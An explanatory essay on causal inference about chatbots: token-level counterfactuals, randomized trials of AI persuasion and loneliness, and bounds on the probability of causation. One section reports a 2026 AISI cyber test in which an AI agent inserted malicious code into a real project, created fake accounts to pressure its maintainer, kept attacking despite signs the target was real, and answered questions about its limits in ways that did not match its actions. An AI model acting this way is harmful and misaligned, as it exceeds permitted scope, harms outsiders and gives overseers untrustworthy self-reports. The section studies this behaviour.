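- It must be at least 0.1, since 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 1.1 and probabilities can't total more than 1 without overlapping. The answer is then at least 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17.

Both extremes are possible. Suppose the system draws a whole number from 1 to 100 and, under the original prompt, says "wait" if the number is 60 or less. The table shows three rules it might follow under the changed prompt.

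| Rule for saying "wait" under the changed prompt | Of the 60 numbers that gave "wait", how many still do | Chance that "wait" would have stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Same number, if it is from 1 to 50 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Same number, if it is from 51 to 100 | 10 | 0.17 |
| New number, if it is from 1 to 50 | 30 on average | 0.50 |

Under all three rules, the chatbot says "wait" 60% of the time with the original prompt and 50% of the time with the changed one, so even a million reruns with each prompt would not show which rule was at work. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two causal models can predict the same results for every intervention and still differ on what would have happened in a particular case.

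The Gumbel method gives 0.83 here because it has a property that Chatzi and colleagues call *counterfactual stability*. This means that a change replaces the chosen token with another only if it raises the other token's probability by a larger factor than the chosen token's. In this example, the property determines the answer without further information about the noise. Under the original prompt, 40 of the 100 numbers give "see". The changed prompt makes "see" more likely and "wait" less likely, so all 40 must still give "see". A total of 50 numbers must give "see" under the changed prompt, so the other 10 must come from the 60 that gave "wait". The remaining 50 of those 60 still give "wait", which is 0.83.

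Stability is a sensible assumption, since it would be strange if an instruction to recommend doctors turned a "see" into a "wait", as the second rule in the table does for 40 of the numbers. But it can fail in practice, because many chatbots discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, and Chatzi and colleagues note that stability is then no longer guaranteed in general. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice partly by precedent, because psychologists have long modeled people as choosing the option with the largest noisy score. Within that family of models, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities, but they acknowledge reasonable alternatives outside it.

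Unlike someone studying people, an AI company can read the code that chooses the tokens. If its chatbot used the Gumbel rule and saved the noise, the company could calculate which token the chatbot would have chosen under the changed prompt. But the answer would apply only to that implementation. Another chatbot with the same probabilities but a different way of drawing tokens might have replied differently to the changed prompt, even though no user could have told the two chatbots apart. It would be odd to blame one company and excuse the other because of how their software turns random numbers into words.

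### Keeping the meaning instead of the words

Reusing the noise for each token can also preserve the tokens an AI chose rather than what it meant by them. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent in a text adventure that sees a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. Suppose we want to know what it would have done if it had seen a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Because the agent picked "2" in the woods, the token method makes "2" more likely in the jungle, even though the first choice was cautious and the second would be reckless. When an agent writes free text, the method similarly carries over particular words, even if they matter less than what the agent meant.

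Their alternative starts by labeling the original action by its meaning, such as "cautious" or "courageous". It infers the noise from this label and uses that noise to predict the label in the new situation. It then picks an action that fits the predicted label, giving more weight to actions the model was likely to choose anyway. In the jungle, this favors options 1 and 3, the cautious ones. The method needs only samples of the model's output, so an outside researcher could use it.

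Pona and colleagues tested it on short biographies, Reddit comments and text-based games with ethical choices, and found that it kept the meaning more consistent than the token method. In one example, they altered a model to change the gender in a biography, and the token method failed to preserve the person's profession.

This is a useful improvement, but the tests measure roughly what the method was designed to do, and nobody has the true counterfactual text to compare its output with. The result also depends on the labels, which the researcher or another language model has to choose. Pona and colleagues acknowledge that the method in a sense predicts outcomes for groups of similar actions, not for individual ones. For the cough, the obvious labels are "wait" and "see a doctor". These would group "it can wait" with "it can wait unless you become breathless", although the second reply might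 send someone to hospital in time. To choose good labels, we would need to know which differences between replies matter to the person, which is the second unknown again.

### Replaying a security incident

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used reruns to investigate a real incident in July 2026. It was testing whether AI agents could break into a simulated computer network and had given them internet access. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how the agent submitted the code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting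 incident* (2026) reports that 43 of the 122 runs used Mythos 5, including nine of the 10 with unsanctioned actions.

The agent had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, which raised the question of whether it would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the point just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They replaced the record of its work so far with a summary, as agents routinely do when the record gets too long. They then added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no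 additions to all 16.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays. Comparing these rates shows that, from this starting point, evidence that the maintainer was real had no visible effect on whether the model attacked, while an explicit prohibition had a large one. Having only 25 replays leaves some room for error, since a model that attacked 89% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of attacking in all 25.

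The unknown noise mechanism matters less here than in the cough example. If a model always attacks without a warning and attacks 12% of the time with one, then the upper and lower limits on the chance that a model that attacked without the warning would also have attacked with it are both 12%, whatever the noise mechanism. When the original behavior was nearly certain, the rate from reruns is therefore close to the probability for the single case.

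But this holds only for a case that starts from the same state as the replays, and the original run started from a different one. In all the replays, including those with no other additions, the researchers replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" in the summary the model would normally have produced with more neutral and accurate wording. The simulator's answers may also have differed from what the real internet would have returned, and models sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of their main analysis for that reason.

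The replays also don't show how likely the attack was when the original run began, because they all start at a point where the model was about to submit malicious code. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, with five runs of each, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. In the original tests, it took unsanctioned actions of any kind in 21% of its runs (9 of 43). These two rates and the replay rate differ so much partly because the runs started from different points, and none of them is the probability for the run that caused the incident.

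Asking the model about its own behavior turned out to be a poor guide to what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 the same edited summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every replay with those additions. A direct question is another change to the prompt, so the answer shows what the model writes when asked, which may not match what it does in the middle of a task.

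The replays used a simulator in place of the real maintainer, so they can't show whether that person would have accepted the code under more pressure, or what would have happened to the software's users.

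## Why can average effects be measured when individual effects cannot?

Rerunning a chatbot can't show what would have happened to the person who read its reply if they had read a different one. Holland's "statistical solution" is to estimate the average effect over many people instead, so the two outcomes being compared can come from different people.

### Why random assignment works

Suppose the chatbot's company tosses a coin for each user who asks about a cough to decide which response they receive. As before, D is 1 for people who receive A ("it can wait") and 0 for people who receive B ("see a doctor this week"). The company wants to know the average effect, E[Y(A) − Y(B)], which it can find in three steps.

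1. E[Y(A) − Y(B)] = E[Y(A)] − E[Y(B)]. The mean of a difference is the difference of the means. This is arithmetic, once we assume no interference between users.
2. E[Y(A)] = E[Y(A) | D = 1], and E[Y(B)] = E[Y(B) | D = 0]. The coin takes no account of how anyone would fare, so the people who receive A are a random sample of the whole group, and so are the people who receive B. This step depends on random assignment.
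3. E[Y(A) | D = 1] = E[Y | D = 1], and E[Y(B) | D = 0] = E[Y | D = 0]. By consistency, the outcome we see in someone who received A is that person's Y(A), and likewise for B.

Together, the steps give

average effect = E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0]

and the company can observe both terms on the right. They are the share of people who got worse after A and the share who got worse after B.

The second step can fail if people or their doctors choose the treatment. Grigoryan's example is a 1975 study in which women on hormone replacement therapy had a 35% lower risk of coronary heart disease than other women. In 2002, a large randomized trial reported a 29% higher risk among women assigned to the therapy. In the earlier study, the women who took hormones tended to be healthier and wealthier to begin with.

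In the angel's table of ten people, three get worse under A and two under B, so the average effect is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The observer's table shows two of five people getting worse after A and one of five after B, which gives an estimate of 0.20. The estimate differs from the true effect because of which five people happened to be assigned to A. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten people to receive A, and the estimates from all of them average exactly 0.10. With more people, the estimate from a single random assignment tends to be closer to the true average effect.

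The second step can't be applied to one person, because a single person has no random half. We can still see what we would learn about one person from a coin toss by giving a score of 2 for getting worse after A, −2 for getting worse after B, and 0 for staying well. Person 1, who gets worse only under A, scores 2 if assigned A and 0 if assigned B. These scores average 1, the true effect. Person 2, who gets worse either way, scores 2 or −2, which average 0, also the true effect.

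So each person's score would be right on average over many tosses at the same moment, but each person gets only one toss. In the observer's table, Persons 1 and 2 both received A and scored 2. In a large group, errors like Person 2's mostly cancel out, so the mean score is a good estimate of the average effect, but nothing cancels the error in a single person's score.

### Two groups with the same rates

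Even a perfect estimate of the average can hide very different effects on individuals. The table compares the original ten people with another ten.

| | First ten | Second ten |
|---|---|---|
| Worse only under A | 1 | 3 |
| Worse only under B | 0 | 2 |
| Worse either way | 2 | 0 |
| Well either way | 7 | 5 |
| Rate of getting worse under A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rate of getting worse under B | 0.20 | 0.20 |
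| Average effect | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fraction harmed by A | 10% | 30% |

Switching the chatbot from A to B would leave one person in the first group better off and nobody worse off. In the second group, it would leave three people better off and two worse off. A company might reasonably view these two changes differently, even though the rates are the same in both groups.

Suppose one person in the first group gets worse either way and another stays well either way. If we swap their outcomes under B, the first person gets worse only under A and the second only under B, but the number of people who get worse under each response stays the same. Two such swaps turn the first group into the second. The swapping has to stop when nobody is left who gets worse either way, so the rates do put some limits on the fraction harmed.

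If we assumed *monotonicity*, meaning here that A never protects anyone, we could rule out the second group. We couldn't rule it out from the rates alone, because they fit both groups equally well.

Suppose that each group stands for a large population with the same proportions. Researchers can't distinguish these populations with an experiment that gives each person one response, however many people take part. A small exception applies when researchers care only about the particular people in a small experiment. Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Counting Defiers*, imagine a doctor with six patients who smoke. The doctor picks three at random and offers to pay them if they quit. Two of these three quit, and so does one of the other three.

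Payment may help some patients to quit and discourage others, so Christy and Kowalski count how often each possible mix of patients would produce the observed result. There are 20 ways to pick three patients out of six. If payment helps two patients and discourages none, 8 of the 20 produce that result, compared with 12 if it helps four and discourages two. The result therefore slightly favors the second mix, in which payment discourages some patients.

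Christy and Kowalski call such evidence weak, and the cough example shows how weak it can be. The result in the observer's table would occur in 70 of the 252 possible draws from the first ten people and in 60 of the 252 from the second ten, so it gives little reason to think the table came from one group rather than the other.

### The spread of individual effects

The error formula that Neyman devised for crop experiments contains the same unknown. If researchers randomly choose N_A of N people to receive A and give B to the other N_B, the variance of the estimated average effect is

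S²_A / N_A + S²_B / N_B − S²_effect / N

S²_A is the variance of Y(A) over all N people, S²_B is the variance of Y(B), and S²_effect is the variance of the individual effects. The square root of the whole expression is the typical size of the error.

The people who received A provide an estimate of S²_A, and the people who received B provide one of S²_B. But the last term depends on how the two outcomes go together in the same person:

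S²_effect = S²_A + S²_B − 2 · S_AB

S_AB, the covariance of Y(A) and Y(B), is high if the people who do badly under A would mostly do badly under B too. It corresponds to the correlation that Neyman could not calculate for his plots, so the data don't identify the spread of individual effects either.

If five people in each group of ten receive A, the first two terms add up to 0.082 in both groups. The last term is 0.010 in the first group and 0.054 in the second. Subtracting it leaves variances of 0.072 and 0.028, which give typical errors of about 0.27 and 0.17. The estimate is more precise in the group where the response matters to more people. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this feature of the formula "a little puzzling".

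This is because the first group has two people who get worse either way, and the second has none. These people can distort the estimate most. If one of them swaps places with someone who stays well either way, the estimate changes by 0.4, because the A group gains a bad outcome and the B group loses one. If the person gets worse under only one of the responses, the same swap changes the estimate by 0.2.

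In practice, researchers usually leave out the last term, which makes the margin of error too wide on average unless the effect is the same for everyone. That is rarely possible with a yes-or-no outcome, because each person's effect must be −1, 0 or +1, and an average of 0.10 can't be the effect on anybody. Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments*, used this fact to improve the estimate. If the average effect is τ, they proved, then

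S²_effect / N ≥ |τ| (1 − |τ|) / (N − 1)

with equality exactly when monotonicity holds. For ten people and an average effect of 0.10, the lower limit is 0.010, which is the first group's value. In one of their examples, 15 of 20 people have the outcome under one treatment and 5 of 20 under the other, and the correction reduces the estimated variance from 0.020 to 0.013. This is a real gain in precision about the average, but it still doesn't reveal the actual spread.

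We learn little about individual effects from a narrow confidence interval around the average effect. Grigoryan warns that a 95% interval for the average is not a range that contains 95% of people's effects. Holland similarly argues that if effects vary a lot, the average may be "irrelevant" to the person we care about, no matter how carefully we estimate it.

### Personalized estimates are still averages

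An obvious response is to look at people who resemble the user more closely. The company could estimate the effect separately for 60-year-old smokers who have been coughing for a month. This gives a conditional average effect:

E[Y(A) − Y(B) | X = x]

where X stands for the recorded characteristics and x for one particular set of values. The same three steps identify it within each group of similar people. Researchers in machine learning often call the result an "individual treatment effect". Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, objects that there is nothing necessarily individual about it.

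In one of his examples, a person's effect is 1 + x + z, where x is a recorded characteristic and z is an unrecorded one. Both average zero, but z varies three times as much as x. Among people with a given x, z averages −x, so their average effect is 1 + x − x = 1, whatever the value of x. A researcher with unlimited data would correctly find the same average effect in every group, even though the effect is negative for about 36% of people.

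Holland suggests comparing average effects across subgroups to check whether the effect could be the same for everyone. Different averages rule out a constant effect, while similar averages may make one plausible. Vegetabile's example shows that this check can miss variation, because every subgroup defined by x has the same average effect even though the individual effects differ widely.

A single trial can also produce conflicting estimates for the same person. In another of Vegetabile's examples, the effect is x₁² − x₂² + z² + 1, where x₁, x₂ and z are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Among people with the same x₁, the average effect is x₁² + 1. Among people with the same x₂, it is 3 − x₂². For someone whose x₁ and x₂ are both 2, the first formula gives +5 and the second gives −1. Both are correct averages for groups this person belongs to. The person's own effect is 1 + z², which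 is always positive, so the second estimate has the wrong sign.

Using both characteristics gives an average of 2, which is better, and in general anything that makes the people in a group more alike is worth recording. But no number of characteristics guarantees that the average equals an individual effect. In the cough example, all ten people in each group might share every recorded characteristic, and the conditional average would still be 0.10 in both groups. Even if a description fitted only one person in the world, that person would have received only one response, so the effect on them still could not be measured.

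At the extremes, individual effects can be inferred from the average effect. If everyone with certain characteristics got worse after A and nobody in that group got worse after B, the group's average effect would be +1. No individual effect can exceed +1, so everyone's effect would have to be +1. Few responses to a cough are likely to determine the outcome so completely.

### How much do chatbots persuade people?

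The largest experiments on the effects of AI conversations are about politics. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a position, then compared participants' average final opinion with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The difference was 11.8 points for one version of GPT-4o, 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. In one of the three experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained a month later.

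This is strong evidence that such conversations change opinions on average. But an average of 12 points could mean that everyone moved 12 points, that a quarter of the participants moved 48 points and the rest didn't move, or that many moved toward the model's position while a smaller number moved away. Comparing each participant's ratings before and after the conversation doesn't settle this, because a rating might have changed without persuasion, and the control group shows only the average size of such changes.

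*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in total, on whether AI could get people to sign real petitions. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic. Because each person either signs or doesn't, 19.7 is the percentage of people who signed only because of the persuasive conversation, minus the percentage whom it put off signing. If it put nobody off, then about one in five of the people who had that conversation signed because of it, but the researchers can't tell which signers those were.

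Conditional averages in the petition study also showed that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the effect on attitudes among people who didn't. A campaign could use this to decide whom to approach, but it would still not know whether a particular supporter would have signed anyway.

Participants in these experiments were paid to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a setting closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered American voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned some of the voters to spend eight weeks with a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.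 The others used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation had an effect of 21 points. The earlier experiments are therefore still good evidence of how persuasive conversations affect people, but they probably overstate what a company could achieve by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions.

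The effect is small partly because 40% of the people assigned to the persuasive version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who had a persuasive conversation because of their assignment. That effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and it is also an average. A small average doesn't show that the chatbot had little effect on each person. An effect of 1 point could mean that it changed almost nobody's answer, or that it persuaded 10% of people and pushed 9% the other way.

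### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. At the end, loneliness was slightly lower with either voice than with text, and slightly higher with personal conversations than with open-ended ones. People who had personal conversations were also somewhat less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

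Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so these comparisons are only between kinds of chatbot use. Loneliness fell a little over the four weeks, but the trial can't show whether people would have been more or less lonely without a chatbot. The estimates are also harder to interpret because they adjust for how long people used the chatbot each day, and people spent more time with the voice versions. Random assignment makes the original groups comparable, but people from different groups who ended up with the same amount of use may not be.

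The trial's most alarming result was that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialized less and were more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so the second step of the proof doesn't apply, and lonelier people may have chosen to use it more.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing use with no use in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the shorter one, and participants who took it reported more contact with other people. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

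This is better evidence than the earlier trial gave on whether ordinary chatbot use makes people lonelier, but it is not conclusive. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey of the main study, compared with 86% of the 14-day group. If the people who dropped out differed in how lonely they would have been, the remaining groups were no longer random samples of the same people. Zhao and colleagues found similar effects after reweighting the data to account for this, but reweighting can correct only for differences they recorded.

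The researchers also asked people in the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed. Of the answers, 41.5% described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a worse or mixed experience. These figures also describe changes over time rather than individual effects, so they are not a count of response types.

Other trials compare different styles of chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 people discuss personal problems for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They didn't spend less time with other people.

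*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. The versions that sought a relationship made people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

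Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to like the chatbot less over the month while becoming sadder to part from it. They treated this pattern as a sign of growing dependence and reported a "number needed to harm" of 23. This means that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, we should expect one more person to show the pattern. The chatbot could be harming one person in 23 and having no effect on the other 22, or it could be harming three and protecting two. In the cough example, the number needed to harm is 10 in both groups, although A harms one person in the first group and three in the second.

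## How much do averages reveal about one person's case?

Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that her cough can wait (response A), and a month later the cough is worse. A large randomized trial has found that 30% of people like her get worse after A and 20% after response B, which is advice to see a doctor this week. Before she read the chatbot's response, these rates would have been a good reason to prefer B. Now she wants to know whether she got worse because of A, and she can learn only part of the answer from the rates.

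Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, distinguish two kinds of question with the example of Ann, who has a headache. In a large randomized trial with people like her, 30% recovered with aspirin and 12% without it. If Ann is deciding whether to take an aspirin, she is asking about the *effects of causes*, and these two numbers are all she needs. But suppose that Ann took the aspirin and her headache went away. Whether the aspirin cured it is a question about the *causes of effects*. We know that she took the aspirin and recovered, but we don't know whether she would have recovered without it.

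John Stuart Mill drew the same distinction in 1843 and thought that the effects of causes were much easier to study. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, argue that the two questions need different mathematics. Ann needs only two ordinary probabilities to make her decision, one for each choice, while the question about her recovery requires potential outcomes.

The woman with the cough received A and got worse, so she is either "worse only under A" or "worse either way". The *probability of causation* is the probability that she is the first type and would not have got worse under B.

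### Limits from two rates

Let h be the share of people harmed by A, meaning those who get worse only under A. The trial gives the totals in this table, and the other entries follow from h and those totals by subtraction.

| | Worse under B | Well under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse under A | 0.30 − h | h | 0.30 |
| Well under A | h − 0.10 | 0.80 − h | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |

No share of people can be negative, so h must be at least 0.10 and at most 0.30. In general, if pA and pB are the rates of getting worse under A and B,

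max(0, pA − pB) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(pA, 1 − pB)

The two groups of ten people in the last section, in which A harmed one person and three people, are the two extremes.

To get the probability of causation, we divide by pA. If a coin decided who received A, the share of harmed people among them is h, and the share who got worse is pA. Everyone whom A harmed is among those who got worse, so the harmed make up h/pA of that group. This gives

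max(0, 1 − pB/pA) ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(1, (1 − pB)/pA)

The probability that A made the woman with the cough worse is between one third and 1, so the cough trial doesn't show whether A is more likely than not to have done so. For Ann, the probability that the aspirin cured her headache is between 0.6 and 1, so it probably did.

The upper limit is below 1 only if pA and pB add up to more than 1. For example, if 90% of people got worse after A and 60% after B, the probability of causation would be between 0.33 and 0.44, so most people who got worse after A would also have gotten worse after B.

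These calculations use other people's outcomes, so they apply to one person only under certain conditions. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2018), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, require that the person be comparable to the people in the trial, given what we know about her. They also require that we learn nothing more about how she would fare from the fact that she received the treatment. If an onlooker sees Ann take an aspirin, he may infer that her headache is unusually bad, and so less likely to go away with or without the drug. Ann already knows how bad it is, so she may be able to use the trial's rates when he can't.

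The limits are also uncertain because every trial has a limited number of participants. If 1,000 people received each response, and 300 got worse after the first and 200 after the second, the 95% confidence interval for the lower limit would run from about 0.22 to 0.43. More participants would narrow this interval but would not close the gap between the lower limit and 1.

### How a person's characteristics change the answer

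We can often learn more by dividing people into groups. Suppose half the people in the trial live near a quiet clinic and half near a crowded one, where patients often catch other infections. The overall rates are still 0.30 and 0.20, but the rates differ between the two halves.

| | Quiet clinic | Crowded clinic | Both halves together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse after A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Worse after B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
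| Fraction harmed by A | 40% to 50% | 0% to 10% | 20% to 30% |
| Probability of causation | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.67 to 1 |

Splitting the group narrows the possible range for the fraction harmed from 10%–30% to 20%–30%. A raises the rate of getting worse by 40 percentage points in the half near the quiet clinic and lowers it by 20 points in the half near the crowded one. These effects partly cancel, so the overall average is an increase of only 10 points. When we calculate the limits separately for each half, protection in one no longer offsets harm in the other.

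Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that averaging the limits over groups in this way gives the narrowest range the data allow. The data give the exact fraction harmed only if, in every group, at least one of the responses leads to the same outcome for everyone. For instance, if nobody near the quiet clinic got worse after B, everyone there who got worse after A would have been harmed by it. Such groups are rare, so we usually get a range.

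The same problem affects advice tailored to each group. The company could send B to people near the quiet clinic and A to people near the crowded one, and only 10% of each half would get worse. Kallus shows that when every group gets the response that is better for it on average, the data are always consistent with nobody being harmed compared with the reverse policy, but they usually can't prove it. In this example, the tailored advice could harm up to 10% of people, and the averages wouldn't show their losses because larger gains to others in the same half would outweigh them.

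Sometimes a single characteristic narrows the range a great deal. *Causes of Effects* (Mueller, Li and Pearl, 2021) describes an invented study of 700 patients who chose for themselves whether to take a drug. Of those who took it, 68% recovered, compared with 54% of those who didn't. But men were more likely than women both to take the drug and to recover, and within each sex the people who took it recovered less often. Using the rates for each sex narrows the possible share of patients who would recover only with the drug from 0–30% to between 0 and about 1%. This assumes that nothing else affected both people's choices and their recovery.

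The split changes the verdict for the woman with the cough. If she lives near the quiet clinic, A very likely made her worse, since the probability of causation is at least 0.8. If she lives near the crowded one, the trial results are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1. If we know the rates for both halves but not where she lives, the lower limit is two thirds. This is the average of the two lower limits, 0.8 and 0, weighted by where the people who got worse after A live: five in six near the quiet clinic and one in six near the crowded one.

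Everyone belongs to many groups, and these can have different rates. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) illustrates it with the case of Charles Shonubi, whom US authorities caught at an airport with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. The court had to estimate how much he had smuggled on all of his trips, of which there were possibly eight. A government statistician used data on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. He could instead have used data on smugglers caught anywhere, or even on toll booth operators, since that was Shonubi's job.

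Medicine has the same problem. Chang and colleagues cite a comparison of three validated heart disease risk scores that doctors can use to decide who should take aspirin. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

Narrowing the group used to judge a case can make the case less clear. Suppose that half of the people near the quiet clinic smoke. Of the smokers, 80% get worse after A and none after B. Of the nonsmokers, 20% get worse after either response. The averages are still 0.50 after A and 0.10 after B. For a smoker who received A and got worse, the probability of causation is 1. For a nonsmoker who did, it could be anything from 0 to 1, although the lower limit was 0.8 before we asked about smoking. That limit was correct for the whole group, but most of the people who got worse after A were smokers.

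Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, respond to Freedman and Stark's objection that group data can't account for everything specific to one person. They reply that if we took every detail into account, the probability of causation would always be 0 or 1, and nobody has the data to calculate it. They recommend using the most specific characteristics for which reliable data exist. This is sensible, but the answer can then change when someone collects more data, even though the person's case hasn't changed. Anyone who reports a probability of causation should therefore say which group it describes.

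Chang and colleagues propose an algorithm to resolve disagreements between models by comparing how well each performs in the groups where they disagree. This could help two researchers agree on a person's rates under A and B. But even if they agreed that the rates were 0.30 under A and 0.20 under B, the probability of causation could still be anywhere from one third to 1.

### If A never protects anyone

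We could get a single number by assuming monotonicity, which here means that no one gets worse only under B. The share of such people, h − 0.10 in the first table, would then be zero, so the fraction harmed would be exactly 10% and the probability of causation exactly one third.

The split data show that this assumption is false. Near the crowded clinic, 30% get worse after B and only 10% after A, so A must protect at least 20% of the people there, which is at least 10% of everyone in the trial.

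The overall rates would have refuted monotonicity only if fewer people had gotten worse after A than after B. Dawid and colleagues consider monotonicity a strong assumption, perhaps too strong, because data can sometimes refute it but can't confirm it.

We could weaken the assumption and say that A never protects anyone near the quiet clinic and never harms anyone near the crowded one. The fraction harmed would then be exactly 20%, the lower limit in the second table. The lower limit is correct whenever the response works in only one direction within each group. But splitting the groups further, by age for example, could refute the new assumption, just as splitting by clinic refuted the old one.

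It may be safer to study how the response works. Suppose that A can affect the cough only by making people delay seeing a doctor. In the trial, 60% of people delay after A and 20% after B. Of those who delay, 40% get worse, compared with 15% of those who don't. This gives the same overall rates of 0.30 and 0.20. If nothing else links people's readiness to delay with how their coughs develop, the fraction harmed can be at most 27%:

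- At most 60% of people delay only under A, and at most 40% of these get worse only if they delay, which makes 24%.
- At most 20% delay only under B, and at most 15% of these get worse only if they see a doctor promptly, which adds 3%.

The upper limit on the probability of causation falls from 1 to 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.9. Dawid and colleagues give an example for Ann in which knowing an intermediate step lowers the upper limit from 1 to 0.76. The lower limit stays the same in both cases.

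### When people choose for themselves

Outside a trial, people's choices can reveal something about how they would fare. Tian and Pearl showed how to combine data on such choices with trial results.

Suppose that outside the trial people choose between two chatbots, one that always answers A and one that always answers B. Half choose each. Of the people who choose the first chatbot, 40% get worse, and of those who choose the second, 30%. The trial's rates are still 30% and 20%. For every 100 people, we can reason as follows:

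1. The trial shows that 20 of them would get worse under B.
2. Of the 50 people who choose B, 15 get worse.
3. The other 5 who would get worse under B must be among the 50 who chose A. So if those 50 had received B, 10% of them would have gotten worse.
4. In fact, 40% of them got worse under A. Their rates are therefore 0.40 and 0.10, and the probability of causation for those who got worse is between 0.75 and 1.

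As a formula, the lower limit is

(share who get worse in ordinary use − pB) / (share who choose A and get worse)

which is (0.35 − 0.20) / 0.20 = 0.75, or 0 if the result is negative. The trial alone gave a lower limit of one third.

The method treats a person's choice as one more characteristic. The trial records what people received, not what they would have chosen, so it can't use this characteristic directly. But subtracting the people who chose B gives the missing rate for the people who chose A.

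In an extreme case, the combined data can show what caused one person's recovery. Suppose that, outside the trial, 12% of all people with headaches take no aspirin and recover. The trial shows that only 12% would recover without aspirin, so nobody who took it would have recovered without it. If Ann took an aspirin and recovered, then the aspirin cured her, as Dawid and colleagues point out.

Data on people's own choices can also change which group seems to benefit most. In an invented example by Mueller and colleagues, a vaccine is in short supply. It raises the survival rate from 37% to 57% among people over 60, and from 45% to 55% among younger people, so the average effect is twice as large for the older group. From the trial alone, the share of people whom the vaccine would save is between 20% and 57% in the older group and between 10% and 55% in the younger one. Adding data on people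 who chose whether to get vaccinated could narrow those ranges to 20% to 40% and 40% to 55%. The vaccine would then save a larger share of the younger group, but its average effect there would be smaller because it would also kill more of them. That is possible in principle but unlikely for a real vaccine. Anyone confident that the vaccine kills nobody should still rank the older group first.

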